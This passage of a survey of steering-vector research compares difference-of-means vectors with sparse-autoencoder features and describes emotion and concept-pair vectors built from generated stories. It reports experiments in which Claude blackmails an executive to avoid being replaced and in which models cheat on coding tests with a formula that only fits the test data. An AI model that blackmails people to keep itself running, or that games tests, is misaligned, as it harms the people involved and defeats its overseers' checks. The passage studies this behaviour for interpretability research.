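This method keeps all of the original vector and adds a large extra amount of the features in $K$. With $m$ between 10 and 100, these features can easily dominate the sum.

The success rates below are for Llama 3.1 8B, with 50 prompts per concept. Each is the share of outputs with the desired behaviour under steering minus the share without it:

| Concept | Mean difference | With SAE | Probe | With SAE |
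|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sycophancy | 18% | 24% | 10% | 22% |
| Corrigibility | 28% | 30% | 6% | 20% |
| Preference for immediate reward | 12% | 18% | 14% | 18% |
| Amazon reviews | 38% | 44% | 18% | 22% |
| Political speech | 20% | 36% | 12% | 22% |
| Twitter sentiment | −2% | 2% | −2% | 8% |

Every success rate rose, but each prompt is worth two percentage points. The corrigibility vector gained only one successful answer, and several others gained two or three. Among the mean-difference vectors, only the one for political speech had a sizeable gain. The researchers also tried seven values of $k$ and five of $m$, but did no comparable search for the plain mean difference. When they amplified features outside the chosen set instead, success rates mostly fell, which suggests that the choice of features matters.

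Like adding more data, this kind of selection reduces only variation unrelated to the labels. Features for a confound such as length would also score well, so the method would amplify them.

### Splitting a vector into components

Another approach is to train an SAE on differences between activations. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (*Disentangling Steering Vectors*, 2026) took the activation at each token of the positive texts, found the most similar activation in a batch of negative ones, and subtracted it. They then trained a small SAE, with 16 features and about four active at a time, on these differences.

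Differences are the SAE's normal input, so the mismatch that Mayne and colleagues found doesn't arise. Feature amounts still can't be negative, but this does less harm because each learned feature is a direction of change, and a feature can represent a decrease. The decoder has no bias, so every reconstructed difference is a sum of the learned directions alone.

The researchers tried this on two contrasts, medical texts versus general instructions and unsafe versus safe replies, in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B at two depths each. To name a component, they steered with it and had a language model compare the steered and unsteered answers. In one setting, the medical vector split into components for cell signalling, treatments, research findings and diseases. All four belong to medicine, but someone using the vector to steer toward diseases would also have been steering with the other three.

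To measure how consistent a vector's effect was, they steered the answers to 128 instructions, had a language model name the main concept that steering had added to each answer, and measured how similar the names were in meaning. In seven of the eight settings, the average similarity was 0.14 to 0.24 for the mean difference and 0.29 to 0.55 for its components. In the eighth, the "unsafe" vector scored 0.50 and its components averaged 0.44. The vector's effect was consistent because it mainly represented cyberattacks, a much narrower concept than "unsafe".

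The SAE accounts for only part of this improvement. Hiramatsu and colleagues kept only components that had a clear interpretation, were relevant to the positive texts and did not duplicate one another. When they applied the same filter to randomly chosen individual differences, those that passed were also more consistent than the mean difference, though usually less consistent than the SAE components. The results show that the method can find purer directions than the mean difference, but not how much of the original vector those directions account for.

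The unsafe vectors also contained components that made the models describe a request as illegal or leave out what it asked for. These components push toward safer behavior, which may explain why adding the unsafe vectors did not reliably make the models more compliant. Models seem to represent harmful content and the tendency to decline it together often enough that both end up in the average.

### AxBench

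Besides decomposition, another way to compare the two tools is to test them on the same tasks. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) did this for 500 concepts in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, at two layers each. The concepts came from the published labels of Gemma Scope features, so each had an SAE feature that supposedly represented it.

For each concept, the researchers collected 144 training texts. Half were answers that GPT-4o mini wrote to include the concept, and half were ordinary answers by the Gemma model. The detection test used new texts of both kinds, plus some difficult negatives in which GPT-4o mini used a related word in a different sense. As with the lie detectors, the score is the chance that a positive text ranks above a negative one.

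In the steering test, the model answered everyday instructions while the researchers added the vector. A language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for containing the concept ($c$), for addressing the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

or zero if any of the three is zero. An answer that is fluent and full of the concept but ignores the instruction therefore scores nothing. For each concept, the researchers chose the best of 14 strengths on half of the instructions and measured the score on the other half.

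These are averages over both models and all four layers:

| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that detects best | 0.917 | 0.157 |
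| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Classifier using only word counts | 0.914 | – |

The difference of means was among the best detectors, with no statistically significant difference between it, the probe and ReFT-r1. It also steered better than the SAE features, although its steering score of 0.239 was low in absolute terms. When compared concept by concept, it had a modest lead, beating the labelled SAE feature 59 per cent of the time.

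Better detection again did not mean better steering. The probe detected concepts almost perfectly but steered worse than the SAE features, as one might expect because its weights correct for variation within each class. Choosing the SAE feature that best detected each concept in the training texts, instead of relying on the labels, raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score, from 0.165 to 0.157.

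High detection scores are also weak evidence of what a direction contains. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 without the model's activations, which Wu and colleagues attribute to statistical biases in text written by language models. Their training texts also have confounds. GPT-4o mini wrote all the positive examples and Gemma wrote all the negative ones, so "written by GPT-4o mini" enters every difference of means with a weight of 1. The positive examples also matched the concept's genre (text, code or maths), while the negative ones were a mixture. For a maths concept, all the positive examples and about 15 per cent of the negative ones concern maths, which gives "maths" a weight of 0.85. The difficult negatives in the detection test partly control for authorship, because GPT-4o mini also wrote those, but they weren't used in training.

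### Which feature to steer with

Wu and colleagues pointed out that the SAE scores partly reflect poor labels. The automatic labels tend to describe single words and miss broader ideas, so a low score could mean either that the feature is useless or that it is useful but mislabeled.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argued that AxBench had used the wrong kind of feature. They distinguish *input features*, which respond to particular tokens in the text, from *output features*, which make the model produce particular tokens. To find the tokens a feature ought to promote, they apply the model's output layer to its decoder direction. They then amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and check whether those tokens become likely. With $r$ the rank of the best-placed token, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary, the output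 score is the increase in

$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

Input features were common in early layers and output features in late ones, and few features were both. One feature was active on the word "primary" but had an output score close to zero. Amplifying it had no useful effect, and eventually the model's output broke down into repetitions of "school", as if continuing from "primary". Amplifying a feature for "hair" with an output score of 0.81 produced a sensible sentence about a girl's hair.

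Arad and colleagues then dropped features with low output scores and repeated the AxBench steering test on the larger Gemma model:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---:|---:|
| SAE features in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, Arad and colleagues, unfiltered | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference of means in AxBench | 0.322 | 0.158 |
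| Prompting in AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

After filtering, the SAE features clearly beat the difference of means. But at layer 31, three quarters of the improvement over AxBench (0.247 of 0.330) was present before any filtering. A difference in steering procedure may explain that part. Arad and colleagues changed the feature's value in the SAE's latent code and decoded the result, whereas Wu and colleagues added the feature direction to the model's activation.

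The filtered score also averages over fewer concepts, because the filter drops any concept whose feature has a low output score, while a difference of means can be computed for any concept with examples. *From Input to Output* (2026) accounts for this by measuring steering scores over the whole range from keeping all the concepts to keeping only a few. In the smaller Gemma model, a filter that used evidence about both a feature's inputs and its outputs did 23.2 per cent better than no filter and 30.5 per cent better than filtering by output score. These figures imply that filtering by output score did about 6 per cent worse than no filter, so its success in the larger model may not carry over.

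Jørgensen and Hansen relabeled SAE features by matching them to the tags that users give to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept the 50 best matches that also passed a threshold for the output score. Steering with these features in the larger Gemma model scored close to LoRA on several sites, though below prompting. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, which suggests that better labels accounted for most of the improvement.

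This is good evidence that SAEs contain features which steer well and have the effects their labels describe. It doesn't show that an SAE has a suitable vector for any given concept, because Jørgensen and Hansen started from the features and kept those with a clear match. They also chose a separate strength for each feature, and some of the concepts were easier, since prompting also did better on them.

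*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing features by their statistical association with a behaviour doesn't reliably find the best ones for steering, and that features pointing in a similar direction to a probe often steer about equally well. An SAE can split one concept across several features, so a single feature may capture only part of what a difference-of-means vector captures.

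*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) tested both methods on making Gemma 2 9B answer in JSON, a structured data format. A mean difference succeeded 97.56 per cent of the time and the best single SAE feature 43.9 per cent. Every answer steered with the mean difference began with "fastjson", but adding that word to the prompt worked less well than the vector, which therefore contained more than the first token of the reply. On maths problems, single SAE features did better than mean differences.

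For writing in lower case, the mean difference and the better of two SAE features performed almost equally well, at 95.56 and 92.22 per cent. Surprisingly, neither feature's label had any apparent connection to lower case. The labels seemed to concern things like audio and punctuation, so a researcher who used labels to identify a vector's component features would have missed both.

### Results with side effects included

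*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) compared 23 methods on the AxBench concepts, in the same two models. It also measured how steering affects fluency, knowledge, mathematics, safety and other abilities. No steering method brought out the concept more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects. Some recent methods beat prompting on the original AxBench score, so the extra measurements changed how steering compares with prompting.

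Their training texts avoid the authorship problem in AxBench. For each concept, one language model wrote both the positive and the negative answers to the same instructions, so the effects of author and genre should largely cancel. The difference of means still steered poorly. In the smaller model, it raised the concept score by 0.31 points out of 2 but lowered relevance to the instruction by 0.27 and fluency by 0.26. Prompting raised the concept score by 0.96 and lowered relevance by 0.11 and fluency by 0.01. So the confounds in the AxBench texts were probably not the main reason for the difference of means' low steering score.

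The difference of means did at least pass the researchers' minimum overall gain of 0.1 in this model, unlike the probe and both SAE methods. Those SAE methods came from AxBench, though, so this isn't a test of the improved selection methods. On a different task, Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, steered models towards seven kinds of question, using SAE features chosen by how often they were active in different sets of texts. This method beat the denoising method of Zhao, Wu and colleagues for six of the seven in Llama 3.1 8B. It also beat a prompted instruction for five of the seven in Gemma 2 9B, so the ranking from AxBench doesn't hold for every task.

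Yang and colleagues also applied vectors made from English texts to instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The difference-of-means vectors brought out the concept about as well as before (0.31), but the loss in relevance grew from 0.27 to 0.61 and the loss in fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. The subtraction should have cancelled the language, because both sets of texts were in English, so the added damage probably comes from how the later layers process the same vector in a different context.

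They also found that weak steering sometimes improved scores on unrelated tests, and that reversing the direction removed or reversed the improvement. The effect of simply disturbing the model wouldn't depend on the direction's sign, so some of the directions must have included, or overlapped with, something that mattered for those tests.

### Features for concepts and features for operations

Using an SAE to list the contents of a vector assumes that the SAE's features are simple. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested one part of this assumption in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, that a feature has the same effect wherever it is active.

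They distinguish features tied to a piece of information, such as the country a city is in, from features tied to an operation, such as copying the word that followed a phrase the last time that phrase appeared. A copying feature performs the same operation each time, but the word it helps produce depends on the prompt, so no fixed list of promoted tokens would describe it.

The researchers used three kinds of SAE at one layer of Gemma 2 2B. As features for operations, they selected those active in at least 90 per cent of a task's examples, across nearly all versions of the prompt. The model's accuracy depended on these small groups of features. In one task, removing nine of them cut accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while removing nine randomly chosen features with similar activity left it at 93.6 per cent on average. None of the operation features were among those for cities and countries.

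They then removed one feature at a time in many contexts and recorded how the model's scores for all possible next tokens changed. If a feature acts as a single direction, these changes should point the same way. With $u_1, \dots, u_n$ the changes in $n$ contexts, each scaled to length 1, the average agreement is

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq k} u_i \cdot u_k$$

Very few features had consistent effects. Three of the 239 features selected for operations, counting each task and SAE separately, had a single stable direction of effect, as did 25 of the 10,632 city and country features with enough data. The city and country features more often had effects that varied within a few dimensions, for example between naming another country and naming a language.

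The criteria were strict and the study covers one layer of one small model, so these proportions may not hold elsewhere. A varying effect also doesn't prove that a feature has several unrelated meanings, because later layers can respond differently to the same change. Hoang and colleagues did not test difference-of-means directions, which might do no better. But the results do undermine using SAE features as a neutral standard, because a clear label can accurately describe when a feature is active without predicting what the feature does.

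The same steering vector can also decompose into different features depending on which SAE a researcher uses. Jørgensen and Hansen cite work by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs trained on the same data learned different features.

Such a list is still useful for generating hypotheses. A researcher who makes a corrigibility vector might balance the answer letters but never think of formality. If the average codes differ strongly in a feature that is active on formal text, the researcher has a reason to check the texts, match them for formality and recompute the vector. The difference-of-means vector alone doesn't reveal this difference, because it is one direction with no labelled parts. A feature's absence from the list is much weaker evidence about confounds than its presence, because the SAE may have no feature for the confound, may have spread it over several, or may have left it in the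 part of the activation that it fails to reconstruct.

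## Vectors from generated stories: emotions and 1,036 concept pairs

Few existing collections of text differ in just one respect, and matching texts for formality or any other property is laborious. Researchers can instead have a language model write the texts. They specify the concept, fix the topic, ban certain words and ask for as many examples as they need. This removes some confounds before any averaging and makes it practical to compute vectors for hundreds of concepts. But the model may portray a concept in the same few ways each time, and those patterns then become part of the vector.

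In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) used this method to make emotion vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They use the term "functional emotions" for behaviour that resembles an emotional human's and is caused by internal representations of emotion concepts. They take no position on whether the model feels anything. They found that adding the "desperate" vector makes the model more likely to blackmail someone. How to interpret this result depends on what else the vector encodes.

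### From stories to vectors

The researchers chose 171 emotion words. For each word, Claude wrote 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence or a student accused of plagiarism. That makes 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in total.

Every emotion has the same 100 topics, so the premises of the stories cancel out of the vectors. If the desperate stories were mostly about evictions and the calm ones about gardens, the vectors would contain evictions and gardens. But Claude still decided what happened within each topic, and this varied with the emotion. In one "desperate" story, a man whose rent cheque has bounced carries his belongings to a pawn shop. If money trouble often accompanies desperation in the stories, it will be in the vector, and "bankrupt" is among the five tokens that the "desperate" vector promotes most.

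The prompt also told Claude never to use the emotion word or a direct synonym, and to convey the emotion through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue and circumstances. Without this ban, the vector for "nervous" might largely encode the word "nervous". But the ban makes other patterns more likely. In the small sample that the researchers published, characters wipe their palms on their jeans in stories for "nervous", "desperate" and "guilty".

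For each story, the researchers averaged the activations over all tokens from the 50th onwards, because the opening may not yet show any emotion. Averaging over many tokens also reduces the effect of anything specific to one position, which was a problem for vectors taken at an answer letter. They then averaged over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean over all 171 emotions. This removes what the stories have in common, including being fiction written by Claude.

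The vectors still responded to some things unrelated to emotion, so the researchers added a last step. They had a model write dialogues between a person and an AI assistant with no emotional content at all, on matters such as programming, geography and summarising documents. They then found the principal components of the activations on these dialogues, which are the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. They kept enough components, $p_1, \dots, p_m$, to account for half of the variance, and removed them from each emotion vector $v$:

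$$v' = v - \sum_{j=1}^{m} (v \cdot p_j)\, p_j$$

The reasoning is that a direction along which emotionless text varies a lot is probably about something other than emotion. But a confound survives the projection if the neutral dialogues hardly vary along it. Suppose that a vector contains 1.0 unit of an emotion, 0.6 of sentence length and 0.6 of bodily description, all perpendicular. If sentence length is a main component of the neutral dialogues and bodily description is not, the projection removes only sentence length, and the vector's cosine with the emotion rises from 0.76 to only 0.86. The projection probably does little to remove details like sweaty palms and pawn shops, because they rarely come up in neutral dialogues about code.

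The projection can also remove part of the emotion if the emotion's direction overlaps with a neutral component. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues, 2026) compared emotion vectors with and without this step in two small Qwen2.5 models. The projection made the vectors better at recognising emotions, but did not consistently help probes that used the vectors to tell positive from negative text.

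For Claude, the projection reduced some of the fluctuation from token to token and left the main findings unchanged. Sofroniew and colleagues also found that each vector was active mostly on the parts of the stories that express or imply the corresponding emotion. They conclude that the vectors mainly represent emotion concepts but are "likely still afflicted by some dataset confounds".

### Does the vector for "afraid" detect fear?

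The first checks used a large collection of documents and chats that had played no part in making the vectors. The passages that activated each vector most strongly showed the matching emotion. The tokens that each vector promotes also fit its emotion. The "sad" vector promotes "grief", "tears" and "lonely", and the top token for "desperate" is "desperate" itself. Since the prompt banned that word from the stories, the model must have connected it with the situations and behaviour in them.

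Passages with the highest activations are easy to over-interpret, because the token where a vector peaks is a poor guide to what the vector encodes. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the method on Gemma 2 27B and measured which tokens the peaks fall on. At least 52 per cent of the vectors peaked on tokens with no conceptual content. Even in documents containing the vector's emotion word, the peak was on that word only 6.1 per cent of the time. This isn't necessarily a fault, since Tigges and colleagues had earlier found that models summarise the sentiment of a passage at neutral positions such as punctuation marks.

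Sofroniew and colleagues then wrote 12 messages that imply an emotion without naming it, such as one from a user who says someone is breaking into their flat. They recorded the activations just before Claude's reply. The intended vector was generally the most active, although "loving" rose in all 12 cases, perhaps because the model was about to give a caring answer. With only one message per emotion, the test can't rule out many other explanations. For example, the "desperate" message combines unemployment, lost savings and an eviction notice, so a vector for money trouble would also pass the test.

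A better test keeps the words fixed and changes only a number. In one prompt, a user reports feeling great after taking some Tylenol, a painkiller that is dangerous in large doses, and asks for more. When the dose rose from 1,000 to 8,000 mg, the "terrified" vector became more active. The increase appeared mainly in later layers, where the model had combined the number with the rest of the sentence. The wording is cheerful at both doses, so a vector that responded only to frightening vocabulary would not have become more active.

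The preference experiment tested whether the vectors also influence choices. The researchers listed 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to defrauding elderly people, and asked Claude to choose between them in pairs. They used all 4,032 ordered pairs, so each activity appeared equally often as option A and option B, which balances out any preference for a letter. They then calculated an Elo score for each activity from Claude's choices.

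The activation of "blissful" on the words describing an activity correlated with the activity's score at 0.71, and the activation of "hostile" correlated at −0.74. The researchers steered on those words for half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised their scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a gain of 212 points means that an activity previously chosen half the time is chosen about 77 per cent of the time. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with the correlation between activation and preference.

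This is good evidence that the vectors affect choices, but weaker evidence that they represent 35 separate emotions. The 171 vectors differ mainly in valence, or how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion is, which accounts for about a quarter of their variance and correlates at 0.81 with human ratings. If the choices depended only on how pleasant an activity seemed, every pleasant vector would correlate positively with preference and raise the scores, and every unpleasant one would do the opposite. That could still produce a high correlation like the 0.85 observed.

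### Blackmail and cheating on tests

In the blackmail test, Claude plays an email assistant at a company. It learns from the emails that another system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final one too often recognised the scenario as a test and never blackmailed anyone. In the cheating test, the model has to write code that passes a set of tests, but it can't pass one or more of them honestly. One such task is to add up the numbers in a list faster than any honest solution can. The numbers in every test list are evenly spaced, so the model can pass by using a formula that gives wrong answers for other lists.

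The steering vectors were just 5 per cent as long as a typical activation:

| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven coding tasks, the cheating rate rose from about 5 per cent with the "desperate" vector subtracted at twice this strength to about 70 per cent with it added.

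The blackmail results suggest that the emotion vectors contain more than valence. Reversing the "desperate" vector reversed its effect, so a general disturbance of the model can't explain the result. Unpleasantness is also an unlikely explanation, since "happy" and "sad" both made blackmail rarer. Subtracting "nervous" led to more blackmail, with fewer moral reservations in the model's reasoning. Adding a little "angry" increased blackmail, but adding a lot made the model expose the affair to the whole company, which removed its leverage.

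However, the vector may encode behavior as well as emotion. In the published stories, desperate characters take drastic steps. One man keeps pursuing a woman although a lawyer has warned him that he will be arrested. Another, about to lose his research project, spends the night emailing copies of his work to his personal account. Calm characters accept what happens. One learns that his party is cancelled and gets on with his reports, and another agrees to play in a new position. If the stories regularly pair desperation with refusing to give up, adding the vector could lead to blackmail and cheating without involving any representation of emotion.

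This possibility is compatible with Sofroniew and colleagues' definition of an emotion concept, which includes the behaviour that goes with the emotion. But if the desperation vector includes drastic conduct, we would largely expect it to make blackmail more likely, so the result is weaker evidence that desperation itself is the cause. Stories in which desperate characters follow the rules and calm ones break them could separate desperation from drastic conduct, much as negated statements separated truth from association.

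The transcripts don't show which explanation is right. When steering towards "desperate" made the model cheat, its reasoning showed no clear signs of emotion, whereas steering away from "calm" produced capital letters and outbursts. The "desperate" result fits the conduct explanation, because steering changed the model's decisions without clearly changing its tone, but it also fits an emotion concept that influences behaviour without showing in the text.

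### Whose emotion, and for how long

Even if a vector encodes only an emotion, it may be unclear whose emotion it is. The story vectors reflect whatever emotion is relevant to the words that come next. During the user's message, they reflect the user's feelings, and starting just before the reply, they reflect the reply's tone. They don't continuously track how the assistant, or anyone else, feels.

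Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues between two speakers with different emotions. They made one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotion and another for the other speaker's. The two vectors for the same emotion were nearly perpendicular, and the story vectors resembled the ones for the current speaker. At least two directions could therefore reasonably be called "angry", and a detector built on one could miss the other.

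The researchers also searched for a direction that always tracks a character's emotion, even while the character hides it or talks about something else. They trained a logistic regression on several kinds of generated dialogue. On new dialogues of the same kinds, it picked the right emotion out of 15 in 39 to 83 per cent of cases, compared with 7 per cent for guessing. But when they applied it to ordinary documents, the highest-scoring passages had little recognisable emotional content. They concluded that the regression had probably learned quirks of the generated text. High accuracy on new text from the same generator is therefore not enough to show that a direction represents the intended concept.

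### Replications and the effect of the author

Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new stories with the original prompt, and checked 300 of them by hand. All but two clearly showed the intended emotion, and none used the banned word. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) varied which model wrote the stories. Two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each wrote nine stories per emotion, and each was then run on both collections.

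All of these studies compared the two main components of the emotion vectors with human ratings of valence and arousal (calm to activated). The last four rows show the highest correlation at any layer, and the first two the correlation at a layer about two thirds of the way through:

| Model that read the stories | Author of the stories | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
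| Gemma 2 27B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |

Valence appears in every row. Arousal depends on which model wrote the stories. Both Gemma and Apertus show it much more strongly with Gemma's stories than with Apertus's, so the cause can't be that a model does best with its own writing. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and in physical signs of arousal, but they haven't tested this. A researcher who used only Apertus's stories might have concluded that neither model represents arousal along a main axis.

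Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated either, despite the correlation of 0.67. When the components came from only the 45 emotions with human ratings, instead of all 171, arousal no longer matched the second component. The result therefore depends on the choice of emotion words as well as the choice of author.

The valence result is more robust but less informative than it looks, because part of it is already present in Gemma's token embeddings, before any layer has taken the context into account. In those embeddings, the correlation with human ratings is 0.48 for valence and 0.18 for arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues expected a simple embedding model to recover a similar arrangement from the stories, and treated their own result as a sanity check.

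Many of the 171 vectors are also nearly the same. In Gemma, the cosine similarity is 0.987 between "afraid" and "scared" and 0.977 between "joyful" and "happy". This overlap is reasonable for near-synonyms, but it means that steering results should be attributed to a group of similar emotions rather than to one word.

Hollowell also reports that on natural text, pairs of vectors with a high cosine tend to be active on the same tokens, with a correlation of 0.907 between cosine and co-activation. Much of this agreement is expected, because if activations varied equally in all directions, the correlation between the scores on two vectors would equal their cosine, whatever the vectors stood for.

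None of this shows that a model needs the emotion directions for anything. Khan and colleagues tested this for sentiment classification, using eight emotion vectors computed from human-written texts instead of generated stories. They removed the space spanned by the vectors and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing random spaces, adjusted so that both changed the activations by the same amount. On tweets, removing the emotion space lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 2.39 percentage points more than removing random spaces did, and the larger model's by 1.10 points more. On sentences from film reviews, the extra drops were 0.66 and 0.57 points, and were no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The models seem to use these directions somewhat to classify sentiment, but can mostly do it without them.

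### Why the opposite matters

Subtracting the mean over 171 emotions makes every vector depend on which emotions are on the list. If the list contained twenty more words for joy, all the other vectors would move away from joy. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, argue that when most of the other emotions are negative, a vector for "calm" will mostly point from negative to positive. They therefore pair every concept with a named opposite, which they call its antagonist, and define each direction by the pair.

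A small example shows why the concept alone isn't enough. Describe an emotion by its valence and its arousal, and let calm be $(0.5, -1)$. The vector for calm then depends on the emotion one subtracts:

| Opposite of calm | Position of the opposite | Resulting vector |
|---|---|---|
| Anxious | $(-0.5, 1)$ | $(1, -2)$ |
| Excited | $(0.5, 1)$ | $(0, -2)$ |
| Bored | $(-0.5, -1)$ | $(1, 0)$ |

A "calm" vector computed against "excited" represents only arousal, while one computed against "bored" represents only valence. The two vectors are perpendicular, but a researcher could label both "calm".

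Scherbakov and colleagues wrote a one- or two-sentence description for each of 1,036 concept pairs, chosen for their relevance to AI safety. The description for genuine goal pursuit versus reward hacking, for example, contrasts an agent that works towards the intended objective with one that exploits the reward system for credit. Two language models then wrote pairs of stories in five languages and ten genres. For each pair of stories, the model first wrote a shared setup with the same protagonist and constraints, then one story for each pole (each side of the concept pair). This produced 1,000 stories per pole, or about 2.07 million in total, for roughly $500. The researchers used the stories to make vectors in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, again averaging activations from about the 50th token.

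The shared setup improves on the emotion stories because it fixes more of the circumstances. When stories share only a topic, such as "a tenant receives an eviction notice", the writer can add money trouble to the desperate version alone.

Naming an opposite doesn't remove valence, however. In the example, calm minus anxious still contains one unit of it. In the real vectors, valence is again the largest shared component and accounts for 23 to 25 per cent of the total squared length. In Llama, the vector for earning trust versus breaking trust has a cosine of 0.90 with this component, so about four fifths of its squared length reflects a general contrast between good and bad. In Qwen, warmth versus coldness has a cosine of 0.94 with empathy versus indifference. The researchers show that such similar vectors are measurably different directions, but steering with one will still largely have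 the effect of the other.

A large overlap may explain some puzzling readings. When Qwen3-8B worked as a coding agent on impossible tasks, the "sycophancy" reading rose whenever it ran the tests and fell when it next edited a file, even though running tests doesn't involve flattering anyone. The high readings may have come from a nearby or correlated direction, which Scherbakov and colleagues warn can happen.

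### Accurate vectors that disagree

How many stories does a vector need? Scherbakov and colleagues measured two things for different numbers of stories. One was accuracy on new stories, scored as in the AxBench detection test (0.5 is chance). The other was the cosine between two vectors for the same pair, made from separate sets of stories. The ranges cover the medians for the three model families:

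| Stories per pole | Accuracy on new stories | Cosine between two vectors |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |
| 500 | – | 0.994–0.995 |

With eight stories, the vectors classify well but point in quite different directions. A simple model of the noise accounts for this. Suppose that unlimited stories would give a vector of length 1, and that using only $N$ stories per pole adds noise with a squared length of $s/N$. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the noise in one vector is nearly perpendicular to the noise in another, so the cosine between them is about

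$$\frac{1}{1 + s/N}$$

The cosines for eight stories imply that $s$ is between 9 and 12.5. For 128 stories, the formula then predicts a cosine of 0.91 to 0.93, which is what the researchers found.

The predicted cosine for 500 stories is about 0.98, and the actual vectors agreed better than that, probably because the smaller samples contained independently drawn stories for each pole, while the samples of 500 kept each story with its partner. The observed cosines correspond to an $s$ of 2.5 to 3, so by this estimate pairing removes around three quarters of the noise.

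The noise does little harm to classification because it is spread over thousands of directions, and a new story varies only slightly along most of them. It matters more for other uses, such as steering. By the same calculation, noise makes up over half of the squared length of an eight-story vector, and steering with that vector adds all of the noise to the model along with the concept. The replication by van der Ben and colleagues used nine stories per emotion, so its individual vectors were probably about as noisy, although fitting components to 171 vectors averages out some of the noise.

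Using more stories does not remove the generator's influence on the vectors. Vectors made from one generator's stories classified the other's stories almost perfectly (0.993 to 0.998), but the two generators' vectors had a median cosine of only about 0.87, an angle of 30 degrees. Random noise can't explain this gap, because vectors from samples of the same size that mixed both generators' stories had cosines above 0.99. Each vector must therefore partly reflect how its generator portrays the concept, as the arousal results also suggested. Classification scores can't reveal this difference, because they are high for both generators' vectors.

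The way the model receives the story matters less. The researchers presented the same stories alone, as a user's message, as an assistant's reply and with headings that name both poles. The average cosine between vectors from two formats ranged from 0.897 to 0.983, depending on the formats and the model. Vectors for pairs about manner, such as verbosity versus terseness, changed the most, and those for pairs such as comforting versus tormenting changed the least. This is a mild test of context dependence, because the story's wording stayed the same. The change of question format that made function vectors perpendicular was a harder test.

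### Use on real text

To test whether the vectors work outside generated stories, Scherbakov and colleagues searched 128,000 chats and 128,000 passages of web text. For each pole, they took the 128 highest-scoring texts and had another language model judge whether the highlighted words expressed the concept. Every pair had at least one confirmed example in every model family, and nearly all had 16 or more.

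That is an easy test to pass when searching so much text. The judge accepted only 49 to 54 per cent of the candidates, even though these were the highest-scoring texts. Chats and web pages may contain few examples of some concepts, such as memory errors in code, so the rejections may not all be due to flaws in the vectors. Still, anyone using such a vector to detect a concept would have to expect many false alarms.

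Steering gave average scores of 1.18 to 1.27 out of 2 at the best layer and strength, on a scale adapted from AxBench. These scores can't be compared with the much lower ones for difference of means in AxBench itself, because AxBench used everyday instructions unrelated to the concept, while every prompt here was already about the theme of the pair. At the highest strength, steering Qwen towards the antagonist made 47 per cent of its answers noticeably repetitive.

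### Concept or vocabulary

Stories about different things use different words, even when they share a setup. In the English stories, "sorry" appears in 39 of 200 stories about admitting error and in none of those about hiding it. A vector could therefore separate the two poles by vocabulary alone.

Scherbakov and colleagues tested how well vocabulary alone separates the two poles of each concept pair. They represented each English story by the frequencies of its words and two-word phrases, and computed a difference of means over those frequencies, without any language model. Over the 1,036 pairs, this method separated new stories with a median score of 0.986. Leaving out 107 common words such as "the" and "to" barely changed the result. Scores were lowest where the poles differ in motive or truthfulness, with 0.719 for egoism versus altruism and 0.834 for truthfulness versus lying.

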